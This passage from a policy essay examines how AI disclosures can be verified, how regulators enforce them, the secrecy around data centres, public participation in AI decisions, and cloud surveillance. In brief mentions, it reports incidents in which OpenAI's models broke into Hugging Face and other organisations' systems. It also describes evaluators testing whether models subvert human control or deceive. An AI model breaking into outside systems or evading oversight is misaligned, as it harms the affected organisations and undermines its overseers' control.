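A rule can give each figure to the right audience and still fail because the figure is wrong, as has happened with American food labels. Shen and colleagues recount that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) randomly sampled food products in 1994 and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for labels, nevertheless abandoned random sampling. From 1998 to 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels, in a market with hundreds of thousands of label claims.

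Federal law doesn't let shoppers sue over a false food label, but it does let competitors sue. The juice maker POM Wonderful, for example, sued Coca-Cola over claims about the pomegranate juice in one of Coca-Cola's drinks. Food labels are easier to check than AI disclosures. An inspector can buy a carton of juice and measure its vitamin C, but nobody can measure what went into a chatbot's training just by buying access to it.

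### What an electricity meter can show

Compute leaves more physical evidence than data does, and the best of it is probably the power bill, because the utility takes the reading and the operator doesn't. Take the example site with 100 megawatts of computing equipment and about 48,000 B200 chips. If the chips ran at 30% of their peak all year, they would perform:

48,000 × (5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.3 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

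Even at full speed, this site could perform only about 7.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, so a developer that claimed 10²⁸ would be exaggerating. But developers have more reason to understate, since legal duties begin above a threshold. A developer could report one training run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under California's threshold, which would be 4% of the computing the site did that year. The meter can't show whether the other 96% went to answering users' questions or to an unreported part of the same run.

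An auditor could compare the job logs with the site's power meter. The site's chips have about 420 million chip-hours available in a year. If the meter shows that they drew full power all year, but the logs list only 300 million chip-hours, jobs are missing from the logs. A developer could also mislabel a training job as inference, so the auditor would need to inspect some of the jobs.

Other records provide rougher checks. If every large buyer reported its stock of chips, a regulator could compare the total with the manufacturers' sales. A shortfall might mean that a company was hiding chips or that some were still in warehouses, and the comparison wouldn't show which company was hiding them. Permits show what an operator planned to build, and satellite images show whether it did. Epoch AI's power estimates, which are based on cooling equipment, are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the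 true figure. That is accurate enough to catch an operator that reports half its real power, but not one that leaves out a fifth. Outsiders can't test whether a developer's compute estimate meets the EU's 30% accuracy requirement, and officials need the developer's own records to do so.

### Why a finished model is weak evidence

An author who distrusts a developer's answer might try membership inference, which tests whether a finished model was trained on a particular work. The tester measures how well the model predicts the text and treats unusually good predictions as a sign of training. But conventional prose is easy to predict anyway, and a model may have learned a novel's best-known passages from reviews. The tester also needs similar books for comparison that the model definitely wasn't trained on. Books published after training meet this condition, but they may be harder to predict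 simply because they mention newer events. Developers of closed models often don't release the probabilities the test requires.

Suppose a writers' union tests 10,000 books, and the developer trained on 1,000 of them. If the test flags 30% of the books the developer trained on and 5% of the others, it flags 300 books correctly and 450 wrongly. There is then a 40% chance that the developer trained on any given flagged book, which is a reason to ask questions but weak evidence for a lawsuit.

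Authors can get better evidence if they plan ahead. A website owner could generate 1,000 nonsense sentences, pick one at random and hide it on a page. If a later model wasn't trained on that page, there is only a one in 1,000 chance that the hidden sentence will be the one the model predicts best. Shen and colleagues list such planted text, known as canaries, among the techniques that need more research. Canaries can't help with text a developer has already collected, and a developer that spots one can delete it and keep the rest of the page.

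Omissions are much harder to detect than false entries. An auditor can test for a dataset that the developer names, but has to guess at an omitted one from among nearly everything ever published. Developers also have more reason to omit a source than to invent one, because inventing a source gains them little and hiding one may avoid a lawsuit.

Some facts about data leave no trace in the model, so nobody can find out by questioning a chatbot whether people consented to the use of their data or what the labellers earned. Shen and colleagues expect regulators to depend on complaints from workers and data vendors who know that a statement is false. Courts can go further by giving data owners access to developers' training data, as in a recent American ruling that Shen and colleagues cite, though the owners had to sue first.

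### Proving what a model trained on

A proof of training data would let an auditor detect data that a developer had left out of its disclosure. Before training, the developer would deposit a digital fingerprint of the whole dataset with a regulator, so that the developer couldn't swap files later. During training, it would regularly save the model's weights and record which data it used between saves. Afterwards, the auditor would pick some of the intervals between saves at random and rerun the training for each with the declared data. If the developer had also used undeclared data in one of those intervals, the rerun should produce different weights.

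The main training run for Apertus 70B took about 6 million GPU-hours. If its makers had divided the run into 1,000 segments, an auditor could rerun ten of them in about 60,000 GPU-hours, or 1% of the original cost. If undeclared data had gone into a fifth of the segments, the chance of picking at least one of them would be:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

If it had gone into only one segment, the chance would be 1%. A small amount of well-chosen training can change a model a lot, so an auditor would do better to rerun short final stages in full.

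The auditor also has to tolerate small mismatches, because the same calculation gives slightly different results on different chips. A forger can try to hide within that tolerance. Shen and colleagues cite *Proof-of-learning is currently more broken than you think*, a 2023 paper by Fang, Jia and others about one such scheme. They also cite work on zero-knowledge proofs, which would let an auditor confirm the calculation without seeing the data but would require a great deal of extra computing. Even a perfect proof would cover only the declared run, not the training of any older model that supplied synthetic data for it.

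### Complaints, contracts and test accounts

People outside a company can check some claims about deployment by using the system or reading public contracts. Suppose a council leaves its benefits-fraud model out of the public register. A journalist could compare the register with the council's procurement records and find a contract with no matching entry. This works less well when a supplier adds AI to software the council already owns, because there may be no new contract. Complaints can reveal some of these systems if claimants' letters mention the model.

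Researchers can use test accounts to check promises about a product. A researcher could register as a 15-year-old, ask a chatbot about self-harm and see whether the promised safeguards appear. To test the council's fraud model, researchers would need the council to give them a test copy, because they can't lawfully file invented benefit claims. To check the model's published error rate, an auditor could review 200 randomly chosen cases from the 4,000 it flagged last year and estimate the share of false alarms to within about six percentage points.

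None of this would verify a developer's usage statistics. OpenAI's figure for how many ChatGPT messages concern personal relationships comes from messages that only OpenAI holds. To check it independently, someone else would have to draw the sample and repeat the labelling under the same privacy rules.

Serious incidents sometimes become known because they affect another organisation. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post.

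### Who can punish a false disclosure

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to check what developers tell it by demanding documents and evaluating their models. It can also order changes and have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that refusing a request for information is itself an offence. The Commission has also opened channels for complaints from the public and from firms that build on other companies' models.

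The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received them, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) describes one set of questions about safety and another about copyright and transparency, with the second aimed especially at companies that had skipped voluntary talks or published no training data summary. The number of summaries roughly doubled between early August and early December. The letters may have contributed to the increase, but so may the new models that companies released in that time.

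The EU AI Office required OpenAI and Anthropic to answer questions about incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. Officials had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Only questions, and no fines, have been reported so far, and cases could be slow. Draft rules described in Rijo's *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (2026) would give the AI Office five years to impose a fine. Various investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years, by which time the company would probably have retired the model.

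California's AB 2013 is much weaker and names no enforcer. The attorney general can sue, but Shen and colleagues doubt that the state has enough AI expertise, and the lack of a standard form makes it hard to tell whether a disclosure is adequate. Private claimants must show that they lost money because of the missing disclosure. This is difficult for an author because her loss comes from the copying, and even if she wins, she can't collect the civil penalty. According to Mills, two U.S. senators proposed a permanent AI Safety Board in September, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

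### When honesty costs more than silence

California's maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, while Anthropic's copyright settlement was $1.5 billion. If an honest list of sources raised a developer's chance of losing a case that size by one percentage point, the expected cost would be $15 million, or 6,000 maximum penalties. A developer that cares only about money would stay silent or post something vague. Shen and colleagues warn that privacy law creates the same incentive, since an admission about personal data can also lead to fines.

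The EU's fines come closer to matching what a company could lose by disclosing honestly. A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million. But a large fine deters a false summary only if someone is likely to discover what was left out, and omissions are the hardest thing to check.

Legislators could instead have courts presume that a developer used a work if the developer failed to answer the owner's question properly. The developer could rebut the presumption by opening its records. A developer that stayed silent to avoid a lawsuit would then be in a weaker position if the owner sued. The presumption could be harsh on small developers that kept poor records of web data, so applying it only to data collected after the law took effect would be fairer.

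An employee may be the only person who both knows about an unlisted dataset and is willing to report it. The EU's new whistleblower tool gives people who work with AI providers a confidential way to do so. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026), published in January, also lets staff report concerns, including retaliation and violations of AI safety laws. Under the policy, contract workers should normally go to their own employer first, unless the concern involves OpenAI employees. Legal protection is safer to rely on than a company's policy, because the company can rewrite the policy.

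### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators desks in their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish some information relevant to safety, including commercially sensitive facts about compute and training. The company therefore wants evaluators to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR work on site with company equipment.

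OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four organisations. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, including how much AI speeds up research | Described as "employee-like" | Anthropic can require redactions of sensitive findings |
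| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, and its training, test and monitoring records | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
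| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | As above, and no results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Model internals, using Goodfire's own tools | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

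Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its six-week pilot is not comparable to the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months, also with a right to explain its limits publicly.

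Outside evaluators have particular difficulty using informal conversations with employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let them publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If an employee mentioned an undisclosed dataset over lunch, they could investigate but couldn't publish the claim on the employee's word alone. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet and that it expects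 to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise.

### Could they certify a published figure?

METR has already come close to doing this. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report, where it gave a central estimate just below two but said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR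 agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers still have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

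Certifying a compute total would be simpler than judging risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because companies don't make standardised claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, for example. But compute is measured in FLOP, and an evaluator could check the total against chip logs and power bills. The evaluator could then publish a short statement giving the figure, its margin of error and the types of records examined, without releasing the logs. None of OpenAI's four pilots includes checking the company's compute total, training data summary or usage statistics.

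The bigger obstacle is independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to the company, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have such ties. An earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, said that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything. These objections don't make METR's findings wrong, and its public disagreement with Anthropic about the warning threshold counts in its favour. But the objections matter for certification, because an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to be gentle with it. A regulator could instead appoint the evaluators and pay them from a levy on all large developers, so a company couldn't end their access after an unwelcome report.

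## How disclosure can support public participation

People need a data centre's certified electricity figure before their town decides whether to approve the project, with enough time to study it and help from someone who can interpret it. Whoever makes the decision must also be required to respond to them. Fortune (2026) reports that Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, and construction began a few weeks later anyway.

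In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power they give people. On the two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials use participation to change residents' minds. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, residents can get information and give opinions but can't make officials act on those opinions. Residents share or hold the power to decide only on the top three rungs: partnership, delegated power and citizen control. Publishing a data centre's water forecast informs residents and a hearing consults them, but they have power over the decision only if a rule or an election gives it to them.

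### What residents learned in Boyce

*In Louisiana, NDAs covered up a data center deal* (Hawkins, 2026) draws on public records requests to reconstruct the secret negotiations over a $3.6 billion data centre. Applied Digital, a Dallas company, is building it on farmland near Boyce, Louisiana, a town of about 1,000 people. The first phase will draw 300 megawatts.

| Date | What happened | What residents could find out |
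|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Applied Digital and the state's economic development agency began signing NDAs | Nothing |
| December 2025 | Applied Digital bought 672 acres for $26.9 million | A land sale, and rumours |
| January–February 2026 | Members of a local development board signed NDAs; the board created a special district covering the land | The district's boundaries |
| March | Site work became visible from the motorway | The company's name, the location and the expected jobs |
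| 23 April | The board approved the deal | The approval, in a public meeting with little discussion |
| 26 May | The state announced the project | Its cost and power demand |
| 5 June | The project's supporters launched a website | Their claims about water, bills and taxes |
| June | The board and the company held a town hall | That an environmental study existed, but not what was in it |

Residents had some warning before the vote. *Could Rapides Parish be home to Louisiana's next big data center project?* (Lowe, 2026), published on 16 March, concluded from public records and job advertisements that Applied Digital was probably planning a data centre. Nine days later, *Construction at Boyce data center site along I-49* (Rapides Parish Journal, 2026) described graded earth and a large white tent on the land. A careful reader of the local business press therefore had about a month to react.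 But Foster Hensel, a beekeeper a few miles away, told Hawkins in August that he had learned of the project only weeks before.

Residents couldn't judge a project just by knowing it existed. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) reports that when Shannon McManus, a former sheriff's deputy, and his neighbours asked about the rumours, they either got no answer or were told the details were confidential. The state's announcement, covered in Muller's *$3.6 billion AI data center campus planned for Rapides Parish* (2026), came more than a month after the vote.

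The website appeared ten days after that. *Louisiana Central Launches Website to Address Public Concerns* (2026) lists its main claims. The cooling system would recirculate its fluid, so the site would use water mostly for kitchens, bathrooms, cleaning and landscaping. Applied Digital would pay for all the power infrastructure it needed. Local public bodies could receive about $575.5 million in taxes over 27 years, or $21 million a year. Residents had asked about these subjects, but the figures came from the project's supporters, who had worked with the company and the electricity utility. To check the claim about bills, residents would need to see the power contract.

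At the town hall, officials and company representatives said an outside study had found that the environmental impact would be negligible. People booed when they said they wouldn't release the study. If it was reassuring, publishing it would have been an easy way to calm the audience.

None of this seems to have changed the deal. Construction has continued, and the first part of the site could open by mid-2027. Ralph Hennessy, the board's executive director, dismissed the critics as "a vocal minority". Residents reached the third rung of Arnstein's ladder, informing, only after the board had voted. The town hall looked like consultation, but the board had already made its decision.

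Applied Digital's chief executive, Wes Cummins, told NPR that secrecy is needed because the company's shares are publicly traded, so a local official who knows about an unannounced site could break insider trading law without realising it. He also admitted that non-disclosure agreements feel "sneaky" to people. The legal risk is real, but announcing the site would also remove it, because everyone would then have the same information. Nor does the risk justify keeping an environmental study secret after the state has announced the project.

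Another Louisiana parish, West Feliciana, did without NDAs for a $10 billion data centre. Officials posted the signed deal online, along with the water and power agreements and the land appraisals. Residents still worry about noise, water and tax breaks, but they can read the terms. The head of Louisiana's economic development agency told Hawkins that without NDAs the agency's work "just doesn't happen". West Feliciana is only one case, but it shows that a large project can go ahead without NDAs.

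### Cancellations, votes and payments

Opposition has stopped many data centres elsewhere. Fortune reported in May that cancellations rose from six in 2024 to 25 in 2025, and that more than 20 followed in the first quarter of 2026. In *Data center cancellations double*, McLaren (2026) reports 16 cancellations in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. The 16 projects represented $64 billion of planned investment. Local governments formally rejected seven of them and blocked four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. The third-quarter count comes from Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*).

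Some published totals are much larger because they include delays. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed that quarter. The group's count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). A delayed project may still open, and some cancelled ones might never have found a tenant, so none of these figures is a good measure of lost computing capacity.

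Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums, or temporary bans, in early 2026. Maine's failed by one vote in the state House. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the number of active opposition groups had grown from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833.

*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) found that voters sided with limiting data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres, including five complete bans, and rejected 13 that favoured them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, another place where Applied Digital works with local officials. Voters there rejected a review requirement. Places that hold such votes usually already have an organised dispute, so these results don't show what people in a typical town think.

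In Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any development that covers more than 50 acres, uses more than 20 megawatts or takes more than 500,000 gallons of water a day (about 1.9 million litres). A project like Boyce's would use 15 times the power limit. The rule puts residents near the top of Arnstein's ladder, but it works only if developers state their demand honestly, and it gives developers a reason to propose sites just under the limit, at 19 megawatts for example. In Louisiana, by contrast, Caddo Parish Commission's *Resolution Requesting Data Center Operators to Produce an Environmental Impact Study* (2026) only asked for a study of how a project that was already scheduled would affect a road where flash floods cut people off from their homes.

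Communities can also bargain for money. In September, Applied Digital announced a $3.2 billion project in Tuscaloosa County, Alabama, that will pay $270 million in "community benefits" over 20 years. According to *Tuscaloosa County lands $3.2 billion data center* (Everett, 2026), it is the first data centre in the state to make such payments. The payments average $13.5 million a year, about 0.4% of the project's cost. The next town to negotiate with the company can use this figure as a starting point, which is a good reason to make every such agreement public.

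### Whether disclosure caused the opposition

There is little evidence that telling people about a project only helps them stop it, though a developer could draw that conclusion from these figures. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that many governments now restrict data centres before anyone has proposed a specific site. No developer's disclosure can have directly provoked those restrictions. Miquel Vila, Data Center Watch's lead analyst, told S&P Global that opposition would probably grow for as long as the building boom did.

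Secrecy has probably made some of the opposition worse. McManus says he accepts the need for data centres but objects to how officials handled this one. In the Caddo Parish Commission's *Work Session Minutes* (2026), a speaker asks for a moratorium and a study committee because "the citizens need more information".

Opposition has also led to disclosure. Microsoft said in March that it would stop using NDAs with local governments, and Google has done the same. In October, Amazon promised to publish more about its energy and water use, and Amazon and Meta said they were reconsidering NDAs. In *Hyperscalers allow more scrutiny of controversial data center plans*, Cooter (2026) takes this as a sign that the protests are working. Disclosure that follows opposition also makes the statistics hard to interpret, since the towns that learn the most may be those where people were already angry enough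 to demand answers.

A better test of whether disclosure increases opposition would compare Pima County, Arizona, where non-disclosure agreements now expire 90 days before a vote, with similar counties that have no such rule. No one has done this yet, but opposition would probably have grown without disclosure, because people can see the buildings going up and fear for their bills. Disclosure may have more effect on what opponents ask for. Residents who know a site's peak demand and water use can ask for limits on them, rather than only trying to stop the data centre.

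### Asking the public how models should behave

AI companies have also invited the public to take part in some decisions about their models. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that the model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), a joint experiment by Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. Participants used Polis, an online tool for voting on short statements and adding new ones, to contribute about 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes.

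Anthropic kept the statements with broad support, merged duplicates and reworded what remained as principles. About half of the ideas overlapped with the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained two small research models, one with each constitution. They did equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained with the public's constitution showed less social bias. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic later used one clause from the exercise to train a model it released.

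OpenAI began with its *Democratic Inputs to AI* programme, announced in May 2023, which gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to build and test ways of collecting public views, such as group discussions by video. The teams reported that people's opinions could change often, that polarised groups were hard to bring to agreement and that people with poor internet access were hard to reach. The grants didn't commit OpenAI to adopting anything the participants decided.

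OpenAI's later work had a more direct effect. In 2025 it had about 1,000 people in various countries rank possible chatbot answers, then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the Spec. Where they disagreed, OpenAI made some changes and rejected others.

Meta and Google DeepMind have tried different approaches to public participation, neither of which gives participants a final say. For its Community Forums, Meta worked with a Stanford laboratory that gives participants briefing material, puts them in small discussion groups and lets them question experts. Google DeepMind's STELA project held discussions with groups whose views AI developers often overlook.

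### Could participants judge what they couldn't see?

One criticism of these exercises is that the companies kept their training data and methods secret, so participants couldn't understand what they were choosing. How much this matters depends on the question. People can decide whether a chatbot should help write political propaganda without knowing how many tokens it was trained on, but to decide sensibly whether a company should keep using a particular dataset, they need to know what is in it and whether the people who created that material agreed to its use.

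Anthropic's participants were mostly answering questions about values, so the criticism is weak when applied to their votes, but it is stronger when applied to the effects of those votes. A participant who wanted an impartial chatbot had no way to know whether adding that principle would make the chatbot impartial or whether other parts of the training would outweigh it. Anthropic did publish the public's constitution and the results of its comparison, so people could see some of the effect afterwards.

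The companies also chose the questions, asking how a chatbot should answer but not whether to train on authors' books or how much compute to use for more capable models. Secrecy may have done most of its harm by keeping these subjects off the agenda, since people rarely ask to vote on a choice they don't know a company is making. A company could test the criticism by giving a randomly chosen half of the participants a detailed account of its data and training and comparing their answers with the other half's.

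### How much power participants had

Ovadya and colleagues propose six "Democracy Levels", modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, to describe how much power an organisation has handed over. Their example is a set of rules on how AI may persuade people. The table's first two columns follow their definitions, and the last adds what outsiders would need to see to check that the arrangement was real.

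| Level | How the rules come about | Disclosure needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company writes them alone | The rules |
| 1 | The public makes recommendations, and the company interprets them as it likes | The recommendations beside the final rules, with reasons for the differences |
| 2 | The public's rules take effect unless the company vetoes or amends them by a procedure set in advance | The procedure, and the grounds for each veto |
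| 3 | The public's rules are binding if they are feasible | Evidence for any claim that a rule isn't feasible |
| 4 | A binding process starts automatically in certain conditions, such as a planned release | The dates and facts that trigger the process |
| 5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to use such processes | Internal records that let those bodies set their own agenda |

*Collective Constitutional AI* fits level 1, because Anthropic decided what to do with the results. So does OpenAI's work on the Model Spec. The Democratic Inputs grants are harder to place, since they mainly paid for prototypes. Grove City, Ohio, has given its residents more power over large developments than these companies gave the public over their models. Its rule comes close to level 4, because a development that exceeds a threshold triggers a binding vote.

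Ovadya and colleagues warn that a binding process can commit an organisation to a bad decision if the participants are poorly informed or unrepresentative. The warning is sensible, but a company could exploit it by keeping the facts secret and then saying that the public knows too little to decide. The company should therefore publish the relevant facts before it decides how much power to give participants. Two of the paper's writers worked at Meta, one of the companies whose exercises it praises.

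### Data trusts and public compute

People could have more lasting influence if they controlled some of what developers need, such as data. In a data trust, many people put their data, or the rights to it, under the control of trustees who have a legal duty to act for them. In 2019, the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence proposed a version in which people could choose between trusts with different aims.

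A trust could make much better use of disclosure than our illustrator could alone. A random sample of a million images from a dataset of a billion would probably miss all 200 of her drawings. But suppose that 5,000 illustrators, each with 200 drawings, formed a trust. If the developer had used just 1% of their million drawings, the expected number in the same sample would be:

10,000 × (1,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000) = 10

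The sample would almost certainly contain at least one of them. The trust could afford the software to find it and a lawyer to write to the developer. It could also collect the prices that developers pay for licences, and use published facts about deployment to check whether a buyer was keeping to the terms. The trustees would owe their members similar openness about who had bought access, for how much and for what purpose.

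A trust can't retrieve drawings that a developer has already copied, and it has little to sell if courts allow developers to copy such work without a licence. It also needs many members, because a developer can easily do without a few thousand drawings. It would have the most bargaining power with scarce material that isn't on the open web, such as medical records, though these also carry the greatest privacy risk.

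Governments give people outside the big companies some control over computing power by buying or borrowing chips and giving time on them to researchers, public bodies and small firms. The United States has run a pilot of its National AI Research Resource since January 2024, and publishes the title, lead researcher and institution of each project it supports. The EU's supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, also publishes how much computing time its projects receive. The Apertus team published the same information about its own allocation on a public Swiss machine. Leading companies don't publish such specific information about their own projects.

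But a list of winners leaves out the applicants a programme turned down. A citizens' panel setting priorities for public compute would need to know how many hours each field had requested and received, why reviewers had rejected applications, and how many hours the winners had used. It could then, for instance, reserve a tenth of the time for hospitals and local governments. Our illustrators' trust could also apply for time to train an image model on drawings whose makers had agreed to this use.

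The public would control only the models it trained. Training the original Apertus took less than a hundredth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-6 Astra, so a panel in charge of a machine sized for Apertus would have no direct say over the most capable systems.

### Does participation just make decisions look legitimate?

Arnstein thought that participation without any transfer of power frustrates people and lets those in charge claim that they considered every side. The Boyce town hall fits this description. Similarly, a company that collects a thousand people's views on how a chatbot should talk to users can call its model democratic while making all the important decisions itself.

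Ovadya and colleagues argue to companies, in part, that democratic processes produce "legitimacy and buy-in" and cost less than complying with new regulation or losing the public's trust. This gives critics some reason to worry, because a company could take it as advice to consult the public just enough to keep regulators away.

They reply that imperfect early exercises build the skills needed for stronger ones, and that a published scale makes it harder to pass off level 1 as anything more. The first claim is plausible, but progress is slow, since Anthropic's experiment is three years old and one clause is a small result. The second holds only if companies state the level before they begin. An organiser could publish, with the invitation, which decision is open, who will make it and when, and the date by which that person must answer participants in writing. If the decision has already been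 made, the organiser should say so in the invitation so that people can choose whether to attend.

Public participation can have later effects even when participants have no formal power. The people of Boyce didn't change their own deal, but McManus's livestream and the national reporting made the NDAs there widely known, and two months later Amazon and Meta were reconsidering their own NDAs. Boyce was one dispute among many, so it is impossible to measure how much it contributed to that change. Hensel told Hawkins that the officials who signed should be ready to answer for it at future elections.

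## Disclosure and surveillance

Residents of Boyce asked about water, electricity bills and taxes, but they could also have asked who would rent the computers. The AI Now Institute wants data centre operators to name their end users. It gives the example of Palantir, which uses the cloud service run from Amazon's data centres and has held contracts with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) since 2011. Naming end users would help the public trace a surveillance system from the building that houses it to the people it monitors. But a list of everyone who rents a computer would also help a government watch journalists and dissidents.

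### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025, three news organisations reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's cyber-intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* drew on leaked company documents and 11 sources in Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. The unit's own servers had room only for the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. The leaked documents suggested that by July the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data in the Netherlands, or about 200 million hours of audio, but they didn't show how much of it was Unit 8200's.

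Intelligence sources said the recordings had helped plan airstrikes in Gaza and find grounds for arrests in the West Bank. Several also said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. The Associated Press, as summarised by Fortune, reported that the army used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted material, which it could then cross-check with its own AI targeting systems.

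Microsoft (2025) had already announced in May that it had interviewed dozens of employees, reviewed documents and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It added that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers or in other companies' clouds. After the August article, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate again. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the new review supported parts of the reporting, including the storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services. Microsoft cut off the unit's access to those services.

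The investigators used Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents and emails, and did not open the customer's files. Microsoft presumably already had much of this material in May. Smith thanked the *Guardian*, one of the three news organisations, because its sources had information that Microsoft's privacy commitments prevented the company from obtaining.

A cloud company could therefore publish useful facts about a government customer without reading any of that customer's data. The table describes the reported system step by step.

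| Step | Who has the facts | Published item that would expose it | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The army intercepts calls | Army | Legal authority, and the number of people covered | Whose calls |
| The cloud stores them | Microsoft | Government customers by ministry, with country and rough volume of storage | What the files contain |
| AI transcribes and translates them | Microsoft | Types of AI service each ministry buys, and how much | What people said |
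| Officers use the results to choose targets | Army | A register entry for the targeting system, with its error rates | Individual targets |
| The data moves to another cloud | New provider | The same customer statement from every large provider | Why it moved |

A statement like this would have shown that Israel's defence ministry kept an enormous amount of data in the Netherlands. It wouldn't have shown that the data was phone calls, so the public would still have needed the leak to learn that. But journalists and shareholders would have had a reason to ask about the data years earlier.

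The last row matters because one company's withdrawal may only move the problem to another company. A *Guardian* article quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported that Unit 8200 seemed to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first story, and that it planned to use Amazon's cloud. Amazon didn't respond to the newspaper's questions.

Israeli officials had worried about exposure from the start, evidently more so in countries where a court could act on it. According to +972 Magazine, the Justice Ministry noted in a 2022 legal opinion that France and Germany required companies to check their supply chains for human rights violations. It warned that courts there might order cloud companies to restrict their services to Israel if the work became known.

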